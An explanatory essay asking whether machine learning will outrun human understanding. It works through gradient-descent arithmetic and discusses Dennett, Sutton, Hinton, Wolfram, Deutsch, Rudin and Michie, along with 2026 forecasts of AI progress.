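# Will machine learning outrun human understanding?

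## Bottom-up learning, and what it means to understand something

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs acquire abilities from examples or practice instead of from instructions that a programmer wrote. Engineers have used it to make programs that translate between languages, play board games, design proteins and prove theorems. Most of the best-known ones are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training adjusts. The people who build a network can describe the training procedure in full mathematical detail, but they usually cannot explain how the finished network arrives at a given answer.

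People disagree about whether machines built this way will outrun human understanding. Some expect the scale and speed of the process to take machines beyond what anyone can comprehend. Others think people can learn what the machines find. Still others argue that a machine without judgment should not hold authority, even if people can still understand what it does. Much of the argument depends on how the learning works and what counts as understanding, and people on different sides often use the same words to mean different things.

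### Two ways to build something that works

Top-down design means building something from a plan that its designer understands in advance. An architect, for example, draws a staircase before anyone cuts the wood, and can say what each piece is for. Ordinary software is made the same way. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a video-game character who speaks a line of dialogue because a programmer put it in.

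In bottom-up learning, a system builds an ability through many small adjustments that reduce error or raise reward, and no one designs the solution. Amodei compares this to growing a plant. A gardener picks the species and sets up the trellis. Similarly, an engineer picks the network's general layout, the kind of data and the rule for adjusting its numbers, but doesn't plan the mechanism that forms inside it.

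The mathematician Alan Turing saw a practical reason for bottom-up learning early on. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) guessed that a program able to pass for human in conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to finish the job, even if they discarded nothing. So he proposed writing a much simpler program, a "child machine", and educating it. The drawback, he warned, was that the teacher would often know very little about what went on inside the machine.

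Douglas Lenat's Cyc project tried the top-down route anyway, by having people enter general knowledge into a computer. According to Book Summaries' notes on *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, a 2017 book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, hundreds of coders defined over a million concepts by hand across thirty years without reaching general intelligence.

Real projects mix the two approaches. In *Mental Evolution*, a review of Dennett's book, Rathkopf (2017) imagines a start-up that uses machine learning to look for new uses of cancer drugs and discovers that one of them helps to prevent dementia. People direct the search from the top and leave little to chance, but nobody involved knows why the drug works.

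### One training step, with numbers

The smallest example of bottom-up learning has a single adjustable number, w, which engineers call a weight. The model is y = wx: it multiplies an input x by w and returns the answer y. Suppose that w starts at 1, the input is 2 and the right answer, the target, is 6. The model returns 2, which is 4 too low. Squaring the miss gives an error of 16. (Squaring makes misses in either direction count as positive, and makes large misses count for more.)

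The next thing to settle is which way to move w. The slope of the error supplies this, since it measures how fast the error changes as w increases. For this model the slope is 2 × (wx − target) × x, which comes to 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that raising w will lower the error. The rule is to move w against the slope, by the slope times a small step size that the engineer chooses, here 0.05:

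new w = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

With w at 1.8, the model returns 3.6, misses by 2.4 and has an error of 5.76. That is one training step, and training consists of repeating it.

| Steps taken | w | Answer (target 6) | Squared error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.76 | −9.6 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 |
| 3 | 2.568 | 5.136 | 0.75 | −3.46 |

Each step closes 40% of the remaining gap, so w approaches 3, where the error is zero. With a step size of 0.25, however, the same rule would move w from 1 to 5, where the model is 4 too high instead of 4 too low. The next step would move w back to 1, and it would keep alternating between the two for ever.

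This procedure is called gradient descent. Anyone who knows division can see at once that w should be 3, but the procedure doesn't use that fact. It reaches 3 by repeatedly adjusting w so that the error shrinks. Google's teaching page *Linear regression* follows a slightly larger model that fits its data well after about a thousand repetitions.

The same rule applies with billions of weights. The network's output depends on all of them together. Training calculates a slope for each weight, showing how the error would change if that weight alone moved a little, then adjusts all the weights at once and goes on to other examples. A language model is at first trained mostly to predict the next piece of existing text. Google's *An iterative approach* says such step-by-step methods are popular because they cope well with large data sets, and the models have grown accordingly. Moonshot AI's *Kimi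 K3* (2026), the announcement of a Chinese language model, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers, which would take almost 89,000 years to read aloud at one a second.

In a large network, individual weights no longer mean much on their own. The small model's w is easy to interpret because the answer is w times the input, but in a large network the effect of one weight depends on a great many others, and the same weight may contribute to unrelated answers. Anyone who has the network can print any weight and redo any multiplication by hand, but they still lack a short account of what all the multiplications amount to. Training didn't require one, because it only measured the error.

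Often there is no known target. Nobody can list the right move for every position in the board game Go, though anyone who knows the rules can tell who won. Training can then use a score, or reward, instead of a target. The program acts, partly at random, and training makes actions that preceded a high reward more likely and those that preceded a low one less likely. If a program chooses between moves A and B with equal odds, picks A and wins, one standard rule with a modest step size would raise the chance of A from 50% to about 55%. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned partly from rewards. Biochemists use a similar method in directed evolution, improving a protein through repeated rounds of mutation, testing and selection. Reward-based training also shapes current language models. The Tribune's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists a reworked system for reward-based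 training among the changes behind Kimi K3's successor.

A reward carries little information. Turing pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed their number, and he pitied the child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. But giving a reward, unlike setting a target, does not require knowing the answer, so someone who can only score results can still train a machine to produce results that nobody had thought of.

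### Competence without comprehension

Dennett uses the phrase "competence without comprehension" for doing something well without understanding what one is doing or why it works. Rathkopf defines competence as the ability to achieve a goal, such as finding food or solving an equation. Comprehension is roughly understanding in the ordinary sense of seeing which principles explain something.

Dennett took the idea from Darwin and Turing. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett (2009) writes that before Darwin, people assumed that anything well designed came from something more exalted than itself. The theory of natural selection reverses this assumption. Organisms vary, and the variants that cope better leave more offspring. Over enough generations, this produces eyes and wings that no one planned. In 1868 an indignant critic complained that, on this theory, to make "a perfect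 and beautiful machine", it "is not requisite to know how to ...". Dennett thinks the critic understood Darwin exactly.

One of Dennett's examples is the sieve that the caddis fly larva uses to gather food from water. It looks much like a lobster trap, and there are good reasons for the shape of both. The makers of lobster traps know most of those reasons and have explained some of them in a patent application. Dennett argues that the reasons for the sieve's shape existed for a very long time before biologists worked them out. Until then no one knew them, since the larva didn't understand them and natural selection has no mind.

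The debt to Turing goes back to a 1936 paper, written when a computer was still a person who did calculations. Dennett's *Atlantic* essay *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* describes how Turing took these clerks as his model and broke their work into steps so small that none of them required understanding. A clerk might have trouble telling 99999999999 from 9999999999, so the procedure compares the digits a few at a time. The resulting rules all have the form "given this symbol and this state, do that", and a machine can follow them to do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

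Turing knew what arithmetic was, though, and so does everyone who designs a calculator. Perhaps the comprehension has only moved from the clerk to the programmer. Dennett raises this objection himself, and some cases fit it. Book Summaries recounts that at Oak Ridge during the Second World War, tens of thousands of people became expert at working dials and levers without knowing that they were enriching uranium, although their superiors knew. Dennett answers that a machine can also learn, and by changing itself can leave its original designer far behind. This happens with trained networks, where the engineers understand the training rule but there may be no one who understands the solution it produces.

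Turing compared training a machine to evolution, with changes in the child machine as mutations and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He expected training to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can choose a suitable mutation. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) gives part of this comparison a mathematical basis. It examines a training method that changes the weights at random and uses the effect on the error, rather than slopes, to determine which changes survive. It shows that for very small mutations, this method is equivalent to gradient descent with added random noise, which disappears in the average over many independent runs. In simulations, the correspondence also held for mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks. The comparison extends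 only to mutation and selection in their simplest form, since a network in training has no offspring or habitat.

Dennett thinks comprehension comes in degrees rather than being either present or absent. In his terms, a processor that reliably adds on command "sorta" understands addition, a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger, a small child sorta understands the sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and Dennett himself sorta understands E = mc². He sees no principled line above which real comprehension begins. He also thinks that as a machine's competence grows, it becomes harder to insist that it comprehends nothing at all. Lindeman (2018), in a review of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, notes that Dennett refuses on principle to say which organism was the first to comprehend anything. John Searle and Roger Penrose are among those who disagree with Dennett. They hold that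 some aspects of the human mind will stay out of reach no matter how many of Turing's steps are combined.

That quarrel is about what goes on in machines, but people's understanding of machines also comes in degrees. If a physicist understands relativity only partly, a Go player likewise understands a machine's best move only partly, and human understanding could decline for a long time before it failed. According to Rathkopf, Dennett himself worried about a world in which people can no longer understand their own creations.

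### Checking, grasping and tracing

Someone who claims to understand a machine's result could mean that they have checked that it is right, that they grasp why it is right, or that they can trace how the machine reached it.

A sudoku puzzle shows the difference between checking a result, grasping it and tracing how it was produced. If a friend hands you a completed grid, you can check in a minute that every row, column and box contains each digit once and that the printed clues are still there. This does not tell you why the top corner has to be a 7. To grasp that, you have to work through the constraints until you see that nothing else fits. You can do all of this without learning whether your friend filled in the grid by logic, by guessing and erasing, or by copying the answer page. If you had watched your friend copy it, you could trace the result completely and still not grasp why the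 digits have to go where they do.

Philosophers have long distinguished knowing from grasping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a reading of Aristotle in which understanding something requires grasping its cause as well as knowing it. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* gives the example of a person who knows that an eclipse occurred without understanding why.

Checks also differ in strength. The sudoku check covers everything that could be wrong with the grid, while many others cover only the cases people happen to have tried. Rathkopf retells an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich about a community in eastern Australia in the nineteenth century. Much of its diet came from the tough, seed-like part of a fern, which people ground into flour and cooked by an elaborate recipe. Only a few steps, including mixing in ash, were necessary to make the food digestible,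 and no one in the community knew exactly which ones. The recipe passed its test at every meal, but a cook who ran out of an ingredient or had to use a different plant would have had no basis for working out what to do. Dealing with such changes is a large part of what grasping is good for.

Tracing how a machine reached a result is harder than it sounds. A full record of a network's arithmetic is easy to make, but it explains about as little as a list of every nerve that fired in a person's brain. Studying only the outputs may not help either. Turing once wrote a program himself for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

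### Three meanings of "overtake"

The mildest form of the claim that machines will overtake people is that they will do things better than people, as they already do in chess. This alone doesn't threaten human understanding, since a coach may understand exactly why a champion wins without being able to play as well.

A stronger claim is that machines will discover things faster than people can absorb them. A specialist might be able to learn any one discovery in a month, but discoveries could still accumulate faster than specialists have time to learn them. Amodei describes a similar race between research into how AI models work and the progress of the models. More researchers, better explanations or slower discovery by machines would all help people keep up, and a growing backlog would be evidence that they are falling behind.

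The strongest claim is that machines will find things no person could ever grasp, however much time they had and however good the teacher. Jacob Browning, quoted in Gardels's *AI May Be Smarter Than We Think*, comes close to hoping for this when he writes of machines "leaping to strange new regions" and using kinds of intelligence that no other being has. Evidence for a limit on human understanding is hard to find, because a result that nobody grasps today looks the same whether its explanation is undiscovered or impossible. Some explanations could also fall in between, if a person could follow every step but would need several lifetimes to read them all.

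Few people doubt that machines will outperform humans at many tasks. They disagree mostly about pace and limits, and evidence about one may have no bearing on the other. For example, a mathematician who takes a year to understand a machine's proof shows that the proof is within human reach, but the machine may have produced a thousand more in that time.

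## The case that machine learning will outrun human understanding

The boldest claim about machine learning is that it will find things no person could ever grasp. The argument for it has five premises, and different people have defended different ones:

1. Blind trial and error finds designs that no designer would have thought of.
2. Methods that use more computation beat methods that people build on their own insight.
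3. Machines learn faster than people and can pool what they learn.
4. What machines learn need not compress into terms that a person can use.
5. Human minds have limits.

The conclusion is that machines will come to use and discover things beyond human understanding. Premises 1 to 3 concern how well and how fast machines learn. Premises 4 and 5 concern understanding, and the argument depends most on premise 4.

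### Blind search and Orgel's second rule

Biologists often find a feature of an organism that looks clumsy and later discover that it is ingenious. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, named this lesson after his colleague Leslie Orgel. Orgel's second rule is "Evolution is cleverer than you are." It is a warning against concluding that evolution can't have done something because you can't think how it would, and doesn't imply that evolution has a mind. DBx (2026), writing on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, quotes Dennett's 1995 account of the rule and thinks it applies just as well to markets.

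The chemistry of life's origin shows why a search without a plan might outdo a planned one. According to Book Summaries, chemists failed for forty years to make certain building blocks of RNA, a relative of DNA, under conditions like those of the early Earth. The obvious plan was to make the sugar and the base separately and then join them. In 2009 Powner, Gerland and Sutherland succeeded by a roundabout route, forming both parts from a common precursor. A sensible designer tends to rule out such routes early, but a blind search could still try them.

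Dennett extends Orgel's rule to learning algorithms, which also search huge numbers of possibilities and find solutions that their users would have missed. On Memetics' *No age of post-intelligent design* (2018) quotes his description of scientists who put in their data, push a button and get an answer they know is good, but have no idea how the machine reached it. He calls this "black box science".

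In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram tried blind search on a problem small enough to follow. He used a cellular automaton, a row of coloured cells that changes step by step. A rule sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. With three colours, the rule has to cover 27 combinations, so there are about 7.6 trillion possible rules. Wolfram wanted a rule that would make the pattern grown from a single coloured cell last exactly 40 steps and then die out. His program began with a rule that did nothing and repeatedly changed one of the 27 entries at random, discarding any change that took the lifetime further from 40, until it found a rule that worked. Other runs found quite different rules, and none of them had a clear mechanism of the kind an engineer would build, such as a counter.

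So blind search can find things that designers miss. But in Dennett's account, the baffled biologists eventually see the point of the design, and he takes Orgel's rule as a reason to get better at reverse engineering, not to give it up. This is evidence that understanding often arrives late, but not that it never arrives.

*On Memetics* raises a different objection to Dennett's idea that science is returning to mindless design. When scientists use a black box they don't understand, the machine might still understand what is going on, in which case comprehension hasn't disappeared from the whole system. This is a fair point, but it gives little comfort to anyone worried about human understanding, since the understanding would now belong to the machine.

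### The bitter lesson

The second premise comes from the history of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) describes a pattern that has recurred over seventy years. Researchers build what they know about a problem into a program, which helps in the short run and is satisfying to do. Then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who use a more general method and far more computation. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computing. With a fixed amount of computation, adding human knowledge is almost the only way to improve a program, but over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, the amount available grows enormously.

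Sutton's first example is chess, where the methods that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves and replies. If a typical position has 30 legal moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play, and looking six ahead means examining 729 million. Faster hardware therefore lets a program search deeper. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game, and Sutton recalls that they took the result badly.

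Go followed about twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods won earlier, in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American military research agency. They beat entries that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. The statistical methods treated speech as a chain of hidden states, each producing certain sounds with certain probabilities. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges and cylinders, but now use neural networks instead.

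Sutton concludes that researchers should stop building their ideas about space, objects or other minds into AI systems, because the real contents of minds are endlessly complex. He wants them to build in only the methods that can find such contents, so that AI agents "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

But these examples all involve some human insight. Sutton himself says that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across the whole picture. People built that in because a cat looks much the same in either corner of a photograph. People also invented the general methods. The lesson is easier to defend as advice about where to apply insight than as a claim that insight is useless.

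It is also weaker evidence about human understanding than it may seem. If the parts of a program that people understand are holding it back, engineers will remove them, and the program will become harder to understand. But heavy computation doesn't always make a program opaque. Learning played little part in Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, and the programmers knew how its search worked even though they could never have carried it out by hand.

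### Faster learners that share what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks digital machines can share what they learn in a way that no brain can match. In *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he's now scared of the tech he helped build* (Heaven, 2023), he says that ten thousand copies of a network could each have different experiences and share the results at once, as if ten thousand people all knew something as soon as one of them learned it.

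This works because the copies have identical weights, so an adjustment that helps one of them means the same thing in all the others. Take two copies of the one-weight model y = wx from the previous section, both with w at 1. One copy sees the input 2 with the target 6, and its slope is −16. The other sees the input 1 with the target 3, and its slope is 2 × (1 − 3) × 1 = −4. They exchange slopes and take the average, −10. With the same step size of 0.05, both then move to

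w = 1 − 0.05 × (−10) = 1.5

Each copy has now learned from an example that only the other one saw. Engineers train large networks in much this way, across thousands of chips. Two people can't do it, because no two brains have the same wiring and the strength of a connection in one would mean nothing in the other. They have to put what they know into words, which is slow and leaves a lot out. (Networks that engineers train separately have a similar problem. They may have the same ability with completely different weights, and averaging those weights usually ruins both.)

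Go illustrates the difference in speed. Someone who plays ten games a day for 50 years plays about 182,500 games. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned only from self-play, played about 4.9 million games in three days, about 27 times as many.

The usual objection is that people learn from far fewer examples than machines do. A Go player who reaches professional strength after ten years at ten games a day has played 36,500 games, less than 1% of AlphaGo Zero's total. Book Summaries cites the linguist Ray Jackendoff as saying that an animal may need thousands of trials to learn to press a lever for a reward, while a person needs a short briefing and a little practice. If machines learn little from most of their experience, they may never get far ahead of people in fields where experience is scarce.

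But the number of examples matters less when examples are easy to produce. AlphaGo Zero used about 134 times as many games as the ten-year professional, and played them about 163,000 times as fast. Heaven also reports Hinton's argument that comparing an untrained network with an adult is unfair, because the adult brings a lifetime of learning to any new task. A trained large language model can pick up a new task very quickly, and he thinks the supposed human advantage then disappears.

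The objection still mostly holds where every example takes time in the real world. A machine can play many games of Go against itself in a night, but a faster computer doesn't shorten a five-year drug trial. Sharing helps, since copies of a system in a thousand hospitals could learn from all their patients at once, but they would still have to wait to see how those patients fared. The speed premise is therefore strongest for games, mathematics and programming, where a computer can generate the examples and score them.

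### When knowledge will not compress

A person usually understands many cases through a short rule that covers them all. For example, the time an object takes to fall from a height h, ignoring the air, is √(2h/g), where g is the strength of gravity. This formula replaces an endless table of heights and times. According to Premise 4, not everything a machine learns will have such a short rule.

David Weinberger, a former philosophy professor, suggested in *Alien knowledge* (dw, 2017), a post on a personal blog, that "knowing the world may require giving up on understanding it." He develops the idea in Aeon's *Our world is a black box*. A program that learns to read handwritten numbers from labelled images does generalise, since it can read handwriting it hasn't seen before. But people may not be able to understand its generalisations, and usually can't apply them without running the model.

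Weinberger's medical example shows how hard such a generalisation might be to compress. Suppose a pattern of veins in the retina predicts arthritis, but only when 50 other factors in the patient's record have certain values, and the values that count for each factor depend on the others. Even if each factor could take only two values, a complete table of the combinations would need 2⁵⁰ rows, more than a quadrillion. Unless the table had some hidden regularity, no description of the generalisation could be much shorter than the table itself.

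Weinberger argues that if such models work, they do so because they have picked up something true about the world, so the world is the real black box. In *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023), he concedes that sometimes a thing is inexplicable only because nobody has found the explanation yet. He also accepts that an explanation only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. Predicting exactly how a coin will fall from a tower would mean accounting for nearby pigeons and distant stars, but nobody concludes from this that falling coins are a mystery.

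Wolfram has a more precise reason to expect that explanations will sometimes be missing. Some processes have shortcuts. In the one-weight model's original training run, the value of w after n steps is 3 − 2 × 0.6ⁿ, so we can put in n = 50 and find that w is less than a ten-billionth short of 3 without computing all fifty steps. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible when it has no such shortcut, so that finding out what it does takes about as much work as running it.

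Wolfram's best-known candidate for irreducibility is a cellular automaton called rule 30, whose cells are black or white. A cell's next colour is black if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. Starting from a single black cell, the middle column runs black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues without any obvious pattern. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether there is a shortcut to the column's later colours. Irreducibility can evidently be hard to prove even for a simple rule.

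In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram presents this limit as a hard one on what AI can do for science, because a machine can't leap ahead of an irreducible process any more than a person can. But a machine can still use such processes. In his view, training picks out complicated processes that happen to give the right results, much as someone might build a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The wall's pattern has no explanation beyond which stones were there. Similarly, anyone can trace every step of the computation and still have no general account of why it works. He doubts that engineers could require understandable mechanisms without losing some of the system's success.

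One of his own experiments complicates this picture. He let a program choose between two simple rules for each cell at each step, and asked for a pattern that would last exactly 50 steps. Random changes again found solutions, most of them convoluted. But a person could get the same result by using the second rule just once, in the right place, a simple solution that random search would normally miss.

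This matters for premise 4 because a solution can be too complicated to understand even when the problem isn't. Here, the complexity came from how the program searched. The model's success is therefore not enough to support Weinberger's inference from "the model is complex" to "the world is complex", since there may be a simpler account that training wasn't designed to find.

Wolfram also says that irreducible processes contain what he calls pockets of reducibility, where shortcuts exist. Nobody can follow all the molecules in a gas, but its pressure and temperature obey simple laws. Trained networks may have similar regularities, though he is unsure whether these will be the ones people care about. On this evidence, it is reasonable to expect that many trained networks won't have a short, complete explanation, but it is much less clear that the facts people discover with them will lack one.

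### The limits of human minds

Premise 5 is usually called cognitive closure, a term from the philosopher Colin McGinn. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. A monkey may be able to understand things that a rat can't. McGinn thinks human minds are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness, though he sees nothing supernatural in it.

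The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which people can solve, from mysteries, which will always be beyond them. In his example, a rat can learn many mazes but can't learn one in which the right turns follow the prime numbers, however much it practices, because it has no concept of a prime. Wolfram takes much the same view of people. In a podcast interview that Castmagic transcribed, he describes human minds as living in "a kind of prison", with a great deal of computation outside that they can't understand.

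Human understanding is limited by time as well as by concepts. A person who read 100 pages a day would need about 274 years to finish a ten-million-page proof, even if every line were easy. A team could divide up the pages. Dennett's main reply to McGinn is that people who share a language can understand together what none of them could understand alone.

Human minds almost certainly have some limit, since brains are finite, but this doesn't show where the limit lies or whether machines are near it. McGinn's argument also requires machines to be able to grasp things that people can't. That is easier to imagine for a program that learns from self-play, with no human examples, than for a language model that is first trained on human writing. A language model might still go beyond human concepts, but McGinn's argument gives no particular reason to think it will.

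### What follows without premise 4

People can understand things they can't do themselves, as a coach can understand a champion's wins. So premises 1 to 3 could all be true, and machines could be far ahead of people at nearly everything, even if a patient person could learn every result. Adding premise 5 isn't enough, because the results might all fall within human limits. The argument works only if some of what machines find can't be compressed into a form that people can take in.

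People could still fall behind simply because machines produce results too quickly. Suppose that machines produce 1,000 results a year that are worth understanding, and that each takes a specialist one month to absorb. Keeping up would take about 83 specialists working full time. If the number of results doubled every year, then after ten years it would take about 85,000.

Compression also affects the size of the backlog. If one principle explained a hundred of the results, a specialist who learned it would understand all hundred with little more effort than one takes. This saving would be impossible if every result needed its own explanation. Premise 4 therefore bears on how quickly people fall behind, as well as on whether there is anything they could never understand.

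### The pace of AI in late 2026

Sevilla and Roldán (2024), in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4–5x per Year*, estimated that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fourfold a year, it grows about a millionfold in ten years. If Sutton is right, that growth should matter more than any clever way to build in human knowledge.

It is less clear whether AI has also begun to speed up its own development. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI had not significantly sped up Google DeepMind's progress, although it wrote most of the company's production code. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed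 to more computation and organisational investment.

A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). His account is hard to reconcile with the October one, which is older but based on measurements.

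Some forecasters now expect the change very soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) sharply shortened the group's forecasts. All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress by a substantial amount. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. *"I was seriously wrong"* (Nextgov/FCW, November 2026) reported that another forecasting group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

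The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. That is limited evidence for such a large revision, and Google DeepMind's October figures point the other way. The forecasts are also only about what AI will be able to do. Even if they are right, how far people fall behind will also depend on how quickly they can learn from AI, and AI might help them learn faster.

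## The case that human understanding can keep up

A person doesn't have to learn as fast as a machine to understand what it has found. A student may need only an afternoon to learn a theorem that took its discoverer ten years. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that can be explained, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that people can understand together what none of them understands alone. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks engineers often use an opaque model where an interpretable one would do. Other researchers want machines to teach people what the machines have learned, and have tested whether this works.

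### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch starts from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory, so an old laptop can eventually do whatever a supercomputer does. He thinks people are universal in a similar way, and that a mind that can create explanations can come to understand anything that can be explained.

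A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, includes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that no amount of speed or memory could make up for, he thinks Rees is claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which he compares to an appeal to the supernatural. He also expects an AI to be a universal explainer. If so, it could be much quicker than a person, but it couldn't understand anything that people never could.

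The weak point in this argument is the step from carrying out a computation to understanding it. A commenter on the LessWrong post recalls knowing enough arithmetic in kindergarten to have learned the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". In principle, they could then have carried out any computation. But they would have had no idea what the manipulations were for, and couldn't have worked them out again after forgetting them. The theory of computation guarantees that a person can follow the steps, but there is no matching theorem about understanding them.

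The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast put a harder case to Deutsch. More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip. The interviewer asked whether one of them could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. A defender of Deutsch can reply that every physicist was once unable to read, and that the claim is about what people could do with enough time, interest and background knowledge. That answers the objection, but "enough time" might then mean several centuries.

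Even if Deutsch is right, his argument only addresses the worry that human minds are too limited. It doesn't show that everything a machine learns has an explanation short enough to be useful. If Weinberger's arthritis pattern had no simpler rule behind it, a universal explainer would still have only the enormous table.

### Understanding shared between people

In the seventeenth century Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s after about seven years of mostly solitary work, but Dennett uses the proof as an example of an achievement that took more than one mind. Ken Ribet had already shown that a counterexample to Fermat's claim would contradict a conjecture about elliptic curves, which are curves defined by certain cubic equations, so Wiles only had to prove enough of that conjecture to rule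 out a counterexample. After he announced a proof in 1993, a colleague's questions exposed a gap, which he and Richard Taylor closed the following year.

Dennett argues that nobody knows the limit of what a whole community can understand with the help of language, notation, libraries and computers. This is his answer to cognitive closure, the idea that some theories are permanently beyond human minds. Philosophers who defend that idea tend to ask what one brain can take in.

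Sharing the work only produces understanding if somebody can follow how the parts fit together. Wiles could use Ribet's theorem without going through its proof each time, because the theorem takes only a sentence or two to state. A neural network doesn't come divided into parts that can be stated so briefly. If a thousand people each studied a thousandth of its weights, each might have nothing to report that made sense without the other 999 parts. For each of them to compare notes with everyone else would take 499,500 conversations.

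Computers also complicate the argument. Someone who does a long calculation with a pencil still supplies all the ideas. When an AI system supplies most of them, people and their tools together may still understand the result, even though the people understand less and less of it.

### Readable models

Rudin questions whether we need so many opaque models. She argued in 2019 that a model doesn't have to be hard to understand to be accurate.

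One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its maker keeps the formula secret. Rudin and her colleagues used data from Florida to search for a short list of rules that would do the same job. Their list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. It is about as accurate as COMPAS. A judge can apply it in a few seconds, and a defence lawyer can object to a particular rule, such as the one that treats men and women differently.

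Rudin also has a general reason to expect this. When data are noisy, many different models predict almost equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. But the noise also makes the COMPAS result less impressive. Both methods are right only about two-thirds of the time, so the tie may mostly reflect how little anyone can predict from such records.

Her claim has held up best for tables of records in which each column already means something, such as age, blood pressure or missed loan payments. It has done worse on photographs, speech and Go positions, where a single pixel or stone means little by itself and the program has to work out which combinations matter. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that justify an answer by pointing to similar parts of known pictures. These do nearly as well as opaque ones at tasks like identifying birds, but they still have a neural network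 inside. There are also exceptions in physics and biology. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the best-known scientific programs have moved from finding equations to predicting without them. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins more accurately than anything that decades of human effort had produced.

Engineers can force a network to reason in human terms. A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that experts have named, then bases its answer only on those. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues explain in *Concept frustration* (2026) that such a model can lose accuracy when the experts leave out a concept the task needs. They imagine a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the two poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. But when the traveller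 dives into the ocean, both distances shrink, which the traveller can't explain without the idea of depth on a round planet.

Parisini and colleagues devised a way to detect this kind of contradiction by comparing the named concepts with features that a second network finds without labels. In their experiments, adding the missing concept brought the human and machine versions closer together. This is encouraging for Rudin's side because it suggests that people can sometimes make a readable model more accurate by learning a new concept. But the method only points to where the missing concept might be, and someone still has to work out what it is.

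### Michie's three grades of learning

In 1988 Donald Michie, a pioneer of AI in Britain, proposed judging learning programs by what they do for people as well as by how well they predict. He distinguished three grades:

- A weak learner gets better at its task as it sees more data.
- A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols that a person could read.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches people, so that they do better than they would have done by studying the same data alone.

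Most machine learning today is weak in this sense, however powerful it is.

Researchers can measure whether a system meets Michie's top grade. They give one group the examples and another group the machine's explanation, and then test both on new cases. The explanatory effect is the second group's average score minus the first's. If it is reliably above zero, people have learned something useful from the machine's explanation.

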